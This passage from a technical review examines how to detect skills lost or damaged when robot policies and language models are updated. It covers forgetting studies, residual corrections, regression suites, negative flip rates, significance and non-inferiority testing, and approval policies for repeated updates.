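The three groups measure loss differently. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of attempts right after learning a task, and in 85%, 60% and 20% after each of three later tasks. Liu, Kim and colleagues average the losses at all the later stages (5, 30 and 70 points), which gives 35. Zhu and colleagues subtract the final score from the score right after learning, while He and colleagues subtract it from the best earlier score. Both methods give 70 here. The average reported by He and colleagues includes the tenth task, which counts as zero because the robot had no time to forget it. Over the nine older tasks alone, the rate is 85.3%. These differences make the rows hard to compare with one another, but they cannot explain the effect of rehearsal, because both figures in a row use the same measure.

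Pretraining mainly affects how much rehearsal a model needs. With 100 stored samples per earlier task, the pretrained VLAs lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small policies lost 40 to 50. With only ten samples, all of them forgot almost everything. He and colleagues' model lost 19.6 points with rehearsal, which fits this pattern if that model stored only 50 samples per task, as their own method does.

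With 1,000 samples, even a Pi0 trained from scratch showed no net forgetting, although it learned the tasks less well than the pretrained version (65.5% average success compared with 86.3%). A smaller policy with a similar success rate (67.8%) lost 19 points to forgetting, so some of Pi0's resistance probably comes from its size or design.

Freezing most of the network does not explain the contrast either. In tests by He and colleagues, a method that trains only an adapter and penalizes departures from the previous model's outputs still lost 72.6 points, because an adapter shared by all tasks can forget like any other network. Zhu and colleagues trained all 2.7 billion weights of Pi0.5, the successor to Pi0, and rehearsal alone prevented the loss.

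He and colleagues' own method, LifeLongVLA, uses two adapters. One learns the new task, the other learns only from stored samples and the previous model's predictions, and a gate sets how much each contributes. This lowered average forgetting to 11.4%. But large losses on individual tasks don't show up in the averages, so an auditor needs the result for every task. Under ordinary rehearsal, success on the fourth task fell from 62% to zero, and with LifeLongVLA it still fell by 36 percentage points.

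A lost skill may be easy to restore. Liu, Kim and colleagues retrained Pi0 on tasks it seemed to have forgotten, and it regained its best earlier performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. A small policy needed 33% to 187% of its original steps. This retraining is possible only if somebody notices the loss and still has the demonstrations.

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting because the tasks resemble one another, the pretraining data may include them, and earlier studies scaled the robot's actions using statistics from tasks it had not yet been trained on. The table supports only a mild version of this claim, since the losses without rehearsal were nearly as large in simulation as on real robots.

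Zhu and colleagues found a problem that a uniform set of tasks can miss. When they alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks, the rehearsal settings that had worked for each group separately no longer protected the two-arm skills. They explain that training on a one-arm task also trains the other arm to stay still. They increased rehearsal from 20% to 30% of training batches and drew two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm examples, which reduced the average loss to 2.7 points.

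All three studies involve much larger updates than a single correction. Zhu and colleagues recorded 300 to 500 demonstrations of each task and trained on each for at least 4,000 steps. One correction should erase far less, but these experiments do not measure how much less.

### Updating the whole policy between episodes

Some systems retrain a policy while people are still correcting it. *RoboPocket* (2026) collects corrections through a phone and draws half of each training batch from the original demonstrations and half from the new corrections. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that sends updated policies back to a working robot between attempts at a task.

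The operator takes over when the robot needs help, and the system labels each action as the human's or the policy's. The learner trains on both kinds of action, but only from episodes that the operator confirms as successful. After every five such episodes, the learner publishes a new version of the policy, which the robot loads before its next attempt. For the task of inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, the session contained 41 successful episodes and about 22 minutes of motion, and the human was in control for 3.7% of the time. The robot could therefore receive eight new versions in one session, and the published procedure includes no test of a version before the robot uses it.

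Gu and colleagues compared updating the policy between episodes with collecting corrections on an unchanged policy for the same length of time and training afterward. In 20 attempts per task, the two approaches tied on one task, and the continuously updated policy had one or two more successes on each of the other three. Final performance was therefore about the same, and the advantage of updating between episodes is that the policy improves sooner.

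They started a separate session for each task, tested only that task, and state that they did not examine long-term retention. One sixth of the training samples came from earlier demonstrations, but these showed the same task, so replaying them would not protect a robot's other skills.

### Small corrections on top of a fixed policy

In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) leave the old policy unchanged and train a small residual policy to adjust its actions. A person pushes a handle on the robot arm while the old policy keeps running, so the system records only the difference the person makes. Once trained, the residual policy adjusts the arm's position 50 times a second and controls how hard the arm presses.

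After 50 corrected episodes, success at flipping books upright on a shelf rose from 40% to 100%, and success at fitting a belt onto two pulleys rose from 20% to 70%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. When the person took over completely, as in HG-DAgger, the same kind of residual policy did 45 points worse on the book task and 30 points worse on the belt task.

The residual policy has to learn when to stay inactive, because nothing automatically turns it off outside the failure it corrects. It learns this from the parts of the recordings in which the person did not push, so it can wrongly become active in unfamiliar situations. Xu and colleagues tested the robot on some books it had not seen, but not on any task other than the two they corrected.

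Their comparisons show that a direct update can harm even the corrected task. Fine-tuning the old policy on the corrections alone lowered success by an average of 30 points on the books and 15 on the belt. Frequent small updates to the residual policy also failed in one test. Xu and colleagues trained the residual policy on 20 episodes, then updated it after each of three further batches of ten. The person had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every time because it inserted its fingers too high. A policy trained once on the same amount of data succeeded every time. This is only one comparison on one task, but it suggests that any system that updates after each correction may face the same risk.

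Adaptive Residual Correction, the gated method that Singh and colleagues tested on a humanoid robot, limits its adjustments to two or three combinations of the arm's seven joint movements, because the human corrections mostly followed those combinations. It also limits when it makes them, using a gate meant to open just before a person would have intervened. A gate trained on moments during the corrections never opened in ten runs without a human, because the person's push had already changed what those moments looked like. A gate trained on the five time steps before each correction opened in all ten.

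In the marker-insertion task, the gate detected only 17 of 36 correction onsets in recordings it had not trained on. Its average precision was 0.137, so it probably also opens in many places where nobody would have intervened and alters actions that needed no repair. Singh and colleagues tested only the three corrected tasks, so they did not measure how these unnecessary adjustments affect other tasks.

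### FlowCorrect and the positions nobody corrected

*FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring side effects of human interventions on a real robot. Its policy generates a sequence of movements by shifting random numbers in a few steps. An adapter of about 10,000 weights changes the direction of these shifts so that they end at the corrected movement. A gate trained on which situations people corrected switches the adapter on or off.

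In each of four tasks, Welte and colleagues chose four starting conditions in which the old policy nearly always failed. A person corrected ten attempts in each condition by nudging the arm with a virtual-reality controller. Successes in these conditions rose from 4 to 134 out of 160 attempts. The researchers then tested 30 object positions per task, which appear to include three of the four corrected conditions.

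The table's last column gives estimated success at the other 27 positions, assuming the success rate at the three corrected positions was the same as in their separate test. "Uncorrected runs" are five successful attempts by the old policy that Welte and colleagues added to the training data, a small form of rehearsal.

| Policy | Three corrected positions | All 30 positions | Other 27 (estimate) |
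|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 3.3% | 49.8% | 55% |
| FlowCorrect | 85.8% | 65.0% | 63% |
| FlowCorrect without the gate | 69.2% | 54.2% | 53% |
| FlowCorrect without uncorrected runs | 80.0% | 55.8% | 53% |
| Whole policy retrained | 90.8% | 57.5% | 54% |
| Whole policy retrained without uncorrected runs | 90.8% | 36.7% | 31% |

The two retrained policies performed identically at the corrected positions. Elsewhere, the policy retrained without uncorrected runs lost almost half of the old policy's success. An operator who repeated only the corrected cases would have seen no difference between the two.

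The gate's benefit is less certain. The updated policies' scores are multiples of 1/120, which suggests one attempt per position in each of the four tasks. With so few attempts, the gate's 11-point advantage could be due to chance.

The gate can also fail to separate two corrections. In the pick-and-place task, one corrected position inside the usual workspace was close to another outside it, and the two needed adjustments in different directions. After training on both, the robot succeeded in all ten attempts at the outer position but only three of ten at the inner one. Welte and colleagues attribute this to the outer correction overriding the inner one. They trained a separate policy for each task, using eight demonstrations, so their experiment cannot show whether a correction to pouring would harm insertion.

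### An edit tested on fifteen other tasks

In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (November 2026), Abbas and Seraj repaired a simulated robot without gradient steps. When told to put "the cube then the banana in the bowl", Pi0.5 usually dropped the cube before reaching the bowl, and it succeeded in 3 of 32 attempts. The same weights succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts when the instruction named the bowl after each object. The robot could evidently do the task but misinterpreted the first wording.

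The edit makes the network process the original wording as it processes the clearer one. Abbas and Seraj took six recorded decisions in which the robot released the cube too early and ran each with both wordings. In 17 layers, they recorded the keys under the original wording (the rows of a matrix K) and the difference the clearer wording made to the layer's output (the rows of V). The change to each layer's weights is

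ΔW = Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + λI)⁻¹ V

where I is the identity matrix and λ penalizes large changes. This is MEMIT's formula with a plain size penalty in place of C₀, the record of old keys. The formula therefore has no information about which other behaviors it should protect.

On 128 new starting positions, the edit raised the number of successes from 27 to 106. It fixed 81 attempts that had failed and broke 2 that had succeeded. A random update of the same size brought no improvement, so the gain came from the edit's direction.

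Abbas and Seraj then ran the edited policy on 15 other tasks, and two improved considerably. The policy picked up eyeglasses in 44 of 64 attempts, up from 22, and its successes at placing a cube to the left of a bowl rose from 8 to 36. It still never succeeded at placing the cube to the right. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, so the edit had side effects, though the ones they detected were beneficial.

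Performance on the other 13 tasks did not change significantly, but this is limited evidence of safety. The old policy never succeeded at four of them in these tests, so performance on those could not get worse. Most of the rest had only 32 pairs of attempts, too few to reliably detect a fall smaller than about 27 points. Abbas and Seraj conclude that deployment would need broad regression checks.

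The location of the edit also mattered. Writing the same repair into the network's final layer prevented 19 of 21 early releases in recorded decisions. In 64 full attempts, however, the robot never succeeded, because it closed its gripper at the very start in 94% of them. The test on recorded decisions missed this failure because the recordings of early releases did not cover the start of an attempt.

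### What twenty trials can detect

Most of the physical experiments above used 12 or 20 attempts per task. Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts before an update and 14 of 20 afterward. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least this large if the update had no effect. If the 40 attempts, 32 of them successful, were divided at random into two groups of 20, the groups would differ by at least this much about 24% of the time (p ≈ 0.24). The robot may have become much worse, but this result is only weak evidence that it did. Successes would have to fall from 18 to 11 before p dropped below 0.05.

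Researchers need about 62 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in success rate from 90% to 70%, and nearly 700 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%. Checking ten other tasks for the larger fall would take about 1,240 attempts, or 41 hours at two minutes each. Running ten tests at the usual 5% threshold would also create up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

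A perfect score is not conclusive either, since 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. Reported gains are similarly uncertain. The improvement Singh and colleagues report on marker insertion, from 3 to 7 successes in 12 attempts, has a p-value of about 0.21.

Partial scores give more information about each attempt than success or failure alone. Zhu and colleagues gave points for steps such as grasping a cup, moving it near its hook and hanging it up, and Gu and colleagues also counted milestones. If a robot used to grasp the cup but miss the hook, and now cannot grasp the cup, it fails the task both before and after the change, but its partial score falls. But the steps within an attempt are not independent, so 20 attempts with four steps each provide less information than 80 separate attempts.

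### What simulation adds

A simulator can run the old and updated policies thousands of times on many tasks without wearing down a robot or needing someone to reset the objects. It can also start both policies from the same scene, so researchers can compare each pair of attempts and count how many the update fixed and how many it broke.

When Abbas and Seraj reran unchanged weights from identical starts, about a third of the paired outcomes differed. In a task of placing a box of butter on a box of raisins, the old policy scored 14 of 16 in one run and 8 of 16 in the next. The edited policy had scored 10, which would have looked like damage if compared only with the first run. Possible causes include small irregularities in the simulator's calculations, which can grow over an attempt.

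If a fraction q of the pairs differ, the smallest change that n pairs can detect with 80% probability is about

2.8 × √(q/n)

With q = 0.3, the smallest detectable fall is 19 points with 64 pairs and 10 points with 256. Detecting a fall of 5 points takes about 940 pairs, which is feasible in simulation but rarely on a physical robot. An audit should include a rerun of the old policy to measure how much the scores vary without an update.

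Running more simulated attempts reduces only the uncertainty about performance in the simulator, not the uncertainty about whether its friction, lighting and camera images match the real robot's or whether its tasks resemble the robot's actual work. Several of the physical experiments used towels, chains and thin belts, which are especially hard to simulate accurately. A fall in simulated success is a good reason to use scarce physical trials on that task, but a stable score is weak evidence about tasks that depend on kinds of contact that the simulator reproduces badly.

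## Regression tests on the old and the updated model

Software developers have long guarded against accidental damage with a regression suite, a fixed set of test cases that they run before and after every change. The same procedure works for model updates. It is far easier to run on a language model than on a robot, since a computer can ask the old and updated models thousands of questions overnight. A suite can check individual behaviors, whereas perplexity mainly shows whether an update has ruined the model.

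*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists what a regression suite might include for an assistant built into clinical research software: questions with agreed answers, requests the assistant should refuse, attempts to extract private data, checks for unequal treatment of different groups, and hostile prompts. Zhou also warns that a new prompt template or a revised document collection can change the answers without any visible change to the product's code. An audit of a weight update therefore has to keep the prompt template and document collection constant.

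### Why average accuracy hides damage

Average accuracy can hide regressions because newly correct answers offset lost ones. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared ways to make a visual question-answering model decline questions that have no right answer. With one training method, accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions fell by only 0.37 percentage points, but the model had lost 62 right answers and gained 41 others. Those gains don't help a user who relied on one of the lost answers.

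An updated model can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases the old one got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared how successive versions of the same models judged the relevance of a passage to a search query. From Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to version 3.5, exact agreement with human judges rose from 46.8% to 54.1% on one collection and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another. However, the newer version got 5.7% of the older one's correct judgments wrong.

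### The negative flip rate

A test case that the old model gets right and the updated model gets wrong is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip. The term comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which Yan, Xiong and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in 2021. They defined the negative flip rate over all N test cases:

negative flip rate = number of negative flips / N

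Xie, Lai and colleagues brought the idea to language models the same year.

Suppose the old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the updated model answers 820 correctly. The gain of 20 could come from 20 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 50 positive flips and 30 negative ones, which would be a negative flip rate of 3%.

Published rates are not always comparable, because some researchers divide by the number of cases the old model got right, as Sheng and Lu (2026) do in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. When they replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice questions fell by only 0.6 points, but the new model missed 277 of the 951 questions the old model had answered correctly. The rate is 29.1% by their definition and 9.2% by the original one, which divides by all 3,000 questions.

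The original rate also cannot exceed the new model's error rate, so it is always low for an accurate model. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides it by that error rate. In the example with 30 negative flips, the updated model makes 180 errors, so one in six of its errors is one the old model did not make.

Before counting flips after a correction, the auditor has to deal with the cases that the correction was meant to change. If a user has corrected the name of a chief executive but the answer key still contains the old name, the test will count the correct new answer as damage.

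### Running both models on the same cases

A paired test gives both models the same cases, prompts and decoding settings, and compares the answers case by case. Pairing removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. If each model answers a separate sample of 1,000 questions with accuracy near 80%, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If both models answer the same 1,000 questions and their results differ on only 16, the standard error is 0.4 points.

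Language models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, and a number called the seed determines those choices. Giving both models the same seed helps only until their answers diverge. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and an update changes nothing, two independent attempts will still look like a negative flip (a correct answer before the update and a wrong one after) with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%. Rerunning the old model shows how many such flips to expect without an update.

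A suite built from cases the old model has passed once will include some that it passed by luck, so even an unchanged model would fail part of the suite on the next run. An auditor might choose cases this way because only cases that the old model gets right can produce negative flips.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which removes the randomness but exaggerates small changes. If the right answer's probability drops from 51% to 49%, the greedy answer can flip even though users who sample from the model would hardly notice. Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) objects to counting flips in single greedy runs for this reason, and borrows the reliable change index from clinical psychology as a remedy. The index divides a change in score by the size of change that measurement error alone would typically produce. To use it on a single question, the auditor has to ask that question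 many times.

A regression test can save compute by repeating only the questions whose results appear to flip, rather than every question. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, the researchers ran 200 problems twice, with different seeds, on the original model and on each of three edited versions. For each edited version, they then used 16 new seeds to repeat the problems that only it or only the original had solved in both runs. Five problems had gone from solved to unsolved, and all five losses persisted in the repeats. Two of the five came from an edit that raised accuracy on other new problems by 4.0 points.

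An average over repeated runs cannot show how many individual judgments change by chance. Yu and colleagues reran their Gemini Flash models three times with the randomness set to zero, and overall agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. This makes the changes in average agreement credible, but equal numbers of judgments could have switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right between runs. The reruns therefore do not show how many of the reported flips were noise.

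### What a number of flips can prove

Suppose an audit finds 12 negative and 4 positive flips. McNemar's test ignores the cases on which the two models agree and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each flip were equally likely to go either way. The chance of 4 or fewer positive flips among 16 is 2,517/65,536, or 3.8%. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to p ≈ 0.077, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. An auditor who cares only about harm could use the one-sided value of 0.038, but has to choose that test before seeing the result.

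McNemar's test only compares the number of negative flips with the number of positive flips, so fifty of each give p = 1 even if every negative flip is a real loss.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Zhang's 62 losses and 41 gains would give p ≈ 0.049, but the 5,626 questions come from only 416 groups of images, and one misread image can cause several wrong answers. The evidence of a net loss is therefore weaker than it would be if the questions were independent.

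Finding no flips is informative only if the suite is large. If the true flip rate is r, the probability of seeing no flips in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of roughly 3/n, so zero flips in 3,000 cases bounds the rate at about 0.1%. One of Zhang's own settings lost none of the 5,626 answers. If the questions were independent, this would bound the rate of loss at 0.05%. Counting by image group shows only that at most about 0.7% of groups contain a loss.

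The same formula gives the number of cases an auditor needs to test. The auditor needs 299 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip when the true rate is 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the true rate is 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995 cases.

These bounds hold only for inputs like those tested. A random sample of English questions, for example, gives no bound for Portuguese ones. Even a representative sample can miss rare behaviors. If an update destroys a skill that one request in 10,000 needs, a random sample of 3,000 requests has only a 26% chance of including a request that needs it. The auditor can instead choose 299 cases for each behavior that matters, or about 15,000 cases for 50 behaviors. This gives a separate bound for each behavior on the list, but no bound for behaviors left off it.

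### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no harm"

An update that breaks five cases and fixes none passes McNemar's test at the 0.05 level, because five changes in the same direction give p = 0.0625. A smaller test suite produces fewer changes, so an operator who counts a non-significant difference as a pass can make a harmful update more likely to pass by testing fewer cases.

Non-inferiority testing, which comes from drug trials, reverses the burden of proof. The operator first fixes a margin, the largest acceptable loss. The null hypothesis is that the loss is at least that large, and the update passes only if the data lead to its rejection. In practice, the whole confidence interval for the change has to lie on the acceptable side of the margin.

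With 12 negative and 4 positive flips in 1,000 cases, accuracy falls by 0.8 points, and the 95% confidence limit on the loss is 1.5 points. The update passes if the margin is 2 points but fails if it is 1 point. If the same 16 flips occurred in only 100 cases, McNemar's p-value would still be 0.077, but the confidence limit on the loss would be 14 points and the update would clearly fail.

Small margins require many test cases. If an update has no true effect on accuracy but 5% of cases flip at random, a test with a 1-point margin needs about 3,100 cases to give the update an 80% chance of passing. A 0.1-point margin requires 100 times as many.

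A margin on accuracy still allows newly correct cases to offset newly wrong ones, so the operator may prefer to limit the negative flip rate itself. Xie, Lai and colleagues formulated model updating as improving a model while keeping this rate at zero or below a chosen constant. If 12 of 1,000 cases flip, the true rate could be as high as 1.9%.

Zhang applied the idea to a switch that replaces an answer with "none of the above" when a score falls below a threshold. Zhang chose the threshold using 183 image groups and evaluated it on a separate set. With a limit of 0.5% on lost answers, the system lost 8 of the 5,626, compared with 298 at the score's standard threshold. If the threshold loses no answers in the 183 groups, the chance of any loss in another group of the same kind is at most 1/184, since the new group would have to be the most extreme of all 184. An operator could set the gate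 on an add-on network in a similar way. The argument requires a single adjustable number, so it does not cover an update that changes the weights freely.

A test suite needs a separate margin for each behavior, because the acceptable loss depends on the behavior and can't be derived mathematically. A loss of one point may be tolerable for trivia questions but unacceptable for a coding assistant's refusals to write malware.

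### A thousand updates

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms in 1,000 harmless updates. If another 20 updates are harmful and the test detects 80% of them, 16 of the 66 alarms are real. Reviewers who find about three false alarms for every real one may stop checking alarms carefully.

False-discovery control limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

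k-th smallest p-value ≤ q × k/m

where q is the accepted share of false alarms. That test and all those with smaller p-values raise an alarm. For ten updates and q = 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.015, 0.028 and 0.045 and the others are above 0.2, the procedure raises three alarms, while the 5% rule would raise four.

This version needs all the p-values at once, but an operator has to decide on each update before the p-values for later updates are available. Online methods such as alpha-investing treat the permitted error probability as a budget. Each test uses up some of it, and some methods return part of the budget after a discovery.

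Which error the budget limits depends on what counts as a discovery. If a discovery means "this update is harmful", the procedure protects reviewers from wasted work, but it also makes alarms rarer and so lets more damage through. If a discovery means "this update is acceptable", as in a non-inferiority test, the same mathematics limits bad approvals. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses the second form. One of its policies keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 updates below 0.2. Spread evenly, that allows each test an error probability of about 1.3%.

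### Choosing the model to compare with

Updates that each pass the regression test can still add up to a large loss. An update that lowers the score by 0.1 points will usually satisfy a 1-point margin if the test suite is large, but 200 such updates lower it by 20 points. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep, which occurs when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved.

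Feng and colleagues simulated repeated updates to a medical classifier. An update could be at most 5 points worse on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and had to be better on at least one of them. In one simulation, every proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved model.

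| Proposed model has to be acceptable compared with | Proposals that slowly get worse | Proposals that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every model approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing only with the last approved model allowed a slow decline. Comparing only with the first model prevented that but let the system lose improvements it had already made. Only comparing with every approved model did well in both simulations.

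The strictest policy improved sensitivity more slowly. When every proposal was a large improvement, it reached nearly the same final sensitivity as the others, but its average along the way was 75.3%, compared with 79.0% for approving everything. For a language model, storing the reference models' answers to the suite means the extra comparisons take little compute.

A budget meant to last forever eventually becomes too small for any update to be approved, so Feng and colleagues renew it as old updates leave the window and suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years. A changing population is a more serious problem because, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out, online testing controls errors only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues where inferior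 models sometimes looked better for a while, their policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating the model.

### When the suite has shaped the update

A regression suite provides independent evidence about an update only if nobody used the suite to choose or train that update. Suppose 5% of 300 cases flip at random between runs, and a developer tries 20 candidate updates that are all as good as the old model. The best candidate will appear to be about 2.4 percentage points better. Rehearsal, or training the update on the suite's own cases, is worse because it protects those cases without protecting similar ones.

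The usual remedy is to hold some tests back. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* used three separate sets of mathematics problems. The model could work freely with the first set, the practice problems, while it searched for an edit to its own weights. It could not see the second set, which had 300 problems. The software tested a proposed edit once on 256 of these, with two answers per problem, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it. The researchers evaluated submitted edits on the third set, which had 490 problems, with eight answers per problem and a statistical test they had fixed in advance. For one edit, they planned a possible second test on additional answers, and they lowered the significance threshold for each test from 5% to 2.9% to compensate.

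Three of the first eight sessions ended without an edit. In two others, the model withdrew its edit after the check showed a gain of only 0.2 points. In the remaining three, the model submitted its edit.

| Session | Gain in the check (standard error) | Gain on the 490 problems | Answers gained | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 (1.2) | 0.5 | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | 6.6 (1.5) | 4.0 | 403 | 246 |
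| 8 | 2.5 (1.2) | 6.6 | 439 | 182 |

Sessions 1 and 8 had the same result in the check but very different results in the final test, perhaps partly because the check cut answers off at a quarter of the length the final test allowed. A small held-out set can screen out useless edits, but it measures an edit's effect poorly. Even the best edit lost 182 answers that the original model had got right with the same seed, though the published counts do not separate real losses from random ones.

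Held-back tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Each decision to approve or reject an update reveals a little about the hidden cases, and over hundreds of updates a developer or an automatic search can learn to pass them. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing each proposed model only on data collected after the proposal, so the data cannot have influenced the model. But somebody has to keep producing correct answers for new cases.

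### Looking for flips without an answer key

Deployed models receive far more questions than anybody can grade, so a signal that picks out the likely flips would help. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu tested the main candidate signals on six updates of openly available models with seven to nine billion weights. Five updates were between successive releases of similar strength: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated the sixth, from Llama 2 to the much stronger Llama 3, as a special case.

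They used greedy decoding on six benchmarks, two each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. As a baseline, they predicted flips from the new model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. They then added one other signal at a time and measured how much the predictions improved on cases not used for fitting. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen non-flip. Guessing scores 0.5.

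The table gives the range over the five main updates. "Drift" measures how much less probable the new model's answer is under the old model. It applies only to written answers.

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Old right answers lost | AUROC of confidence | Change from adding drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7–29.3% | 0.82 to 0.85 | – |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4–47.2% | 0.65 to 0.74 | – |
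| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6–23.6% | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2–55.2% | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4–25.4% | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1–14.0% | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations, but all 30 had negative flips. The rates are weak evidence about single corrections, because a new release involves far more training than one correction does. The GPQA rates also reflect a good deal of guessing, since these models scored close to the 25% expected by chance.

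No signal worked for every task and update. Confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and was usually sufficient for school mathematics. Signals that compare the two models added more on harder mathematics and programming, but not for every update. The programming results are especially uncertain because HumanEval had only 10 to 17 flips per update. Combining signals rarely beat using the best single one.

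Difficulty for the old model did not fully explain the flips. The old model's low confidence predicted them well on MMLU-Pro, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.84, but hardly better than chance on HumanEval. For the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the AUROC on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, meaning that flips tended to occur on questions where the old model was more confident.

All these scores assume we already know which of the old model's answers were right. Without that knowledge, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because a model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong. Measures of change in the answer probabilities identify changed answers almost perfectly, but they do not show whether the update corrected an answer or made it wrong.

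Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. For Qwen2.5 on school mathematics, confidence caught 40.0% of the flips and drift in token probabilities caught 26.7%. For Gemma 2 on HumanEval, confidence caught none, while the comparison with the old model caught 29.4% and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. They chose these signals after seeing the results, and an operator with a new update would not know which one to trust. The signals still help decide which ungraded answers a person should read first.

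### Forecasting which examples a correction will damage

Whole releases only loosely resemble the update that follows one correction. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, studied a much closer case. They corrected one wrong answer at a time with up to 100 gradient steps on that example alone, then retested the model on 3,600 examples from 36 tasks it had learned earlier. Depending on the setup, between 1% and 10% of the examples flipped from right to wrong.

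In one case, Jin and Ren corrected FLAN-T5's answer to a question about which of four options is not a type of research that an evaluation could use. Afterward, the model no longer classified "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates. Jin and Ren traced this change through the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. On the corrected question, the scores of "not" and "duplicates" fell by 3.38 and 3.78, which had no effect because both words were already very improbable there. A small part of this drop carried over to the weight-loss question, where the score of "duplicates" fell from −2.23 to −2.63 and that of "not" fell from −2.30 to −2.56, leaving "not" with the higher score.

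No list of topics related to research methods would have included that example, but the transfer can be estimated from gradients. To a first approximation, the change at another example equals the change at the corrected one multiplied by a ratio of gradient products, much like the fraction p in a ROME edit. Calculating these products for all the weights takes too much computation, so Jin and Ren trained a small network to estimate from two examples whether correcting one would damage the other. They combined its estimate with a record of how often earlier corrections had damaged each example.

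They scored the forecasts by F1, which is high only if the forecaster finds most of the damaged examples and raises few false alarms. The table shows updates that changed more of the model than its final layer.

| Model and kind of update | F1 from the damage record alone | F1 with the trained forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| BART0, all weights | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 (780 million weights), all weights | 48.4 | 51.5 |
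| FLAN-T5 (780 million), adapter | 43.9 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 (3 billion), adapter | 41.4 | 43.0 |

An operator can get much of the benefit from only a record of the cases that earlier updates broke. The trained forecaster's advantage over this record shrinks for corrections from tasks it had not trained on, where its F1 on BART0 was 50.1, compared with 46.2 for the record. Over a long series of corrections, the forecaster also missed a growing share of the damage, though its alarms remained about as reliable.

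Forecasts of this quality can still make it practical to use a large collection of test cases. Suppose an operator has 100,000 stored cases, an update damages 1,000 of them, and a forecaster finds half of the damaged cases with one false alarm for every hit. Testing the 1,000 cases it flags would reveal about 500 damaged cases, while testing 1,000 random cases would reveal about 10. The operator still needs a random sample to estimate the overall flip rate, because the forecaster chose the flagged cases for being fragile.

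Jin and Ren used their forecasts to choose examples for rehearsal. After single corrections to BART0, this reduced the net loss of accuracy on old examples from 8.0% to 2.2%, while rehearsing random examples reduced it to 3.9%. An operator who rehearses examples has to test on other cases, because the rehearsed ones are no longer independent evidence. For FLAN-T5, the net loss was below 0.15% even without rehearsal, although at least 1% of the examples had flipped from right to wrong, which suggests that newly right answers offset most of the losses.

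These are small models from before 2024, and the forecaster needs many trial corrections before it can learn. It also ranks only stored examples, so finding damage to a behavior with no stored example requires a search that doesn't rely on a fixed test suite.

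## Searching for changes that nobody thought to test

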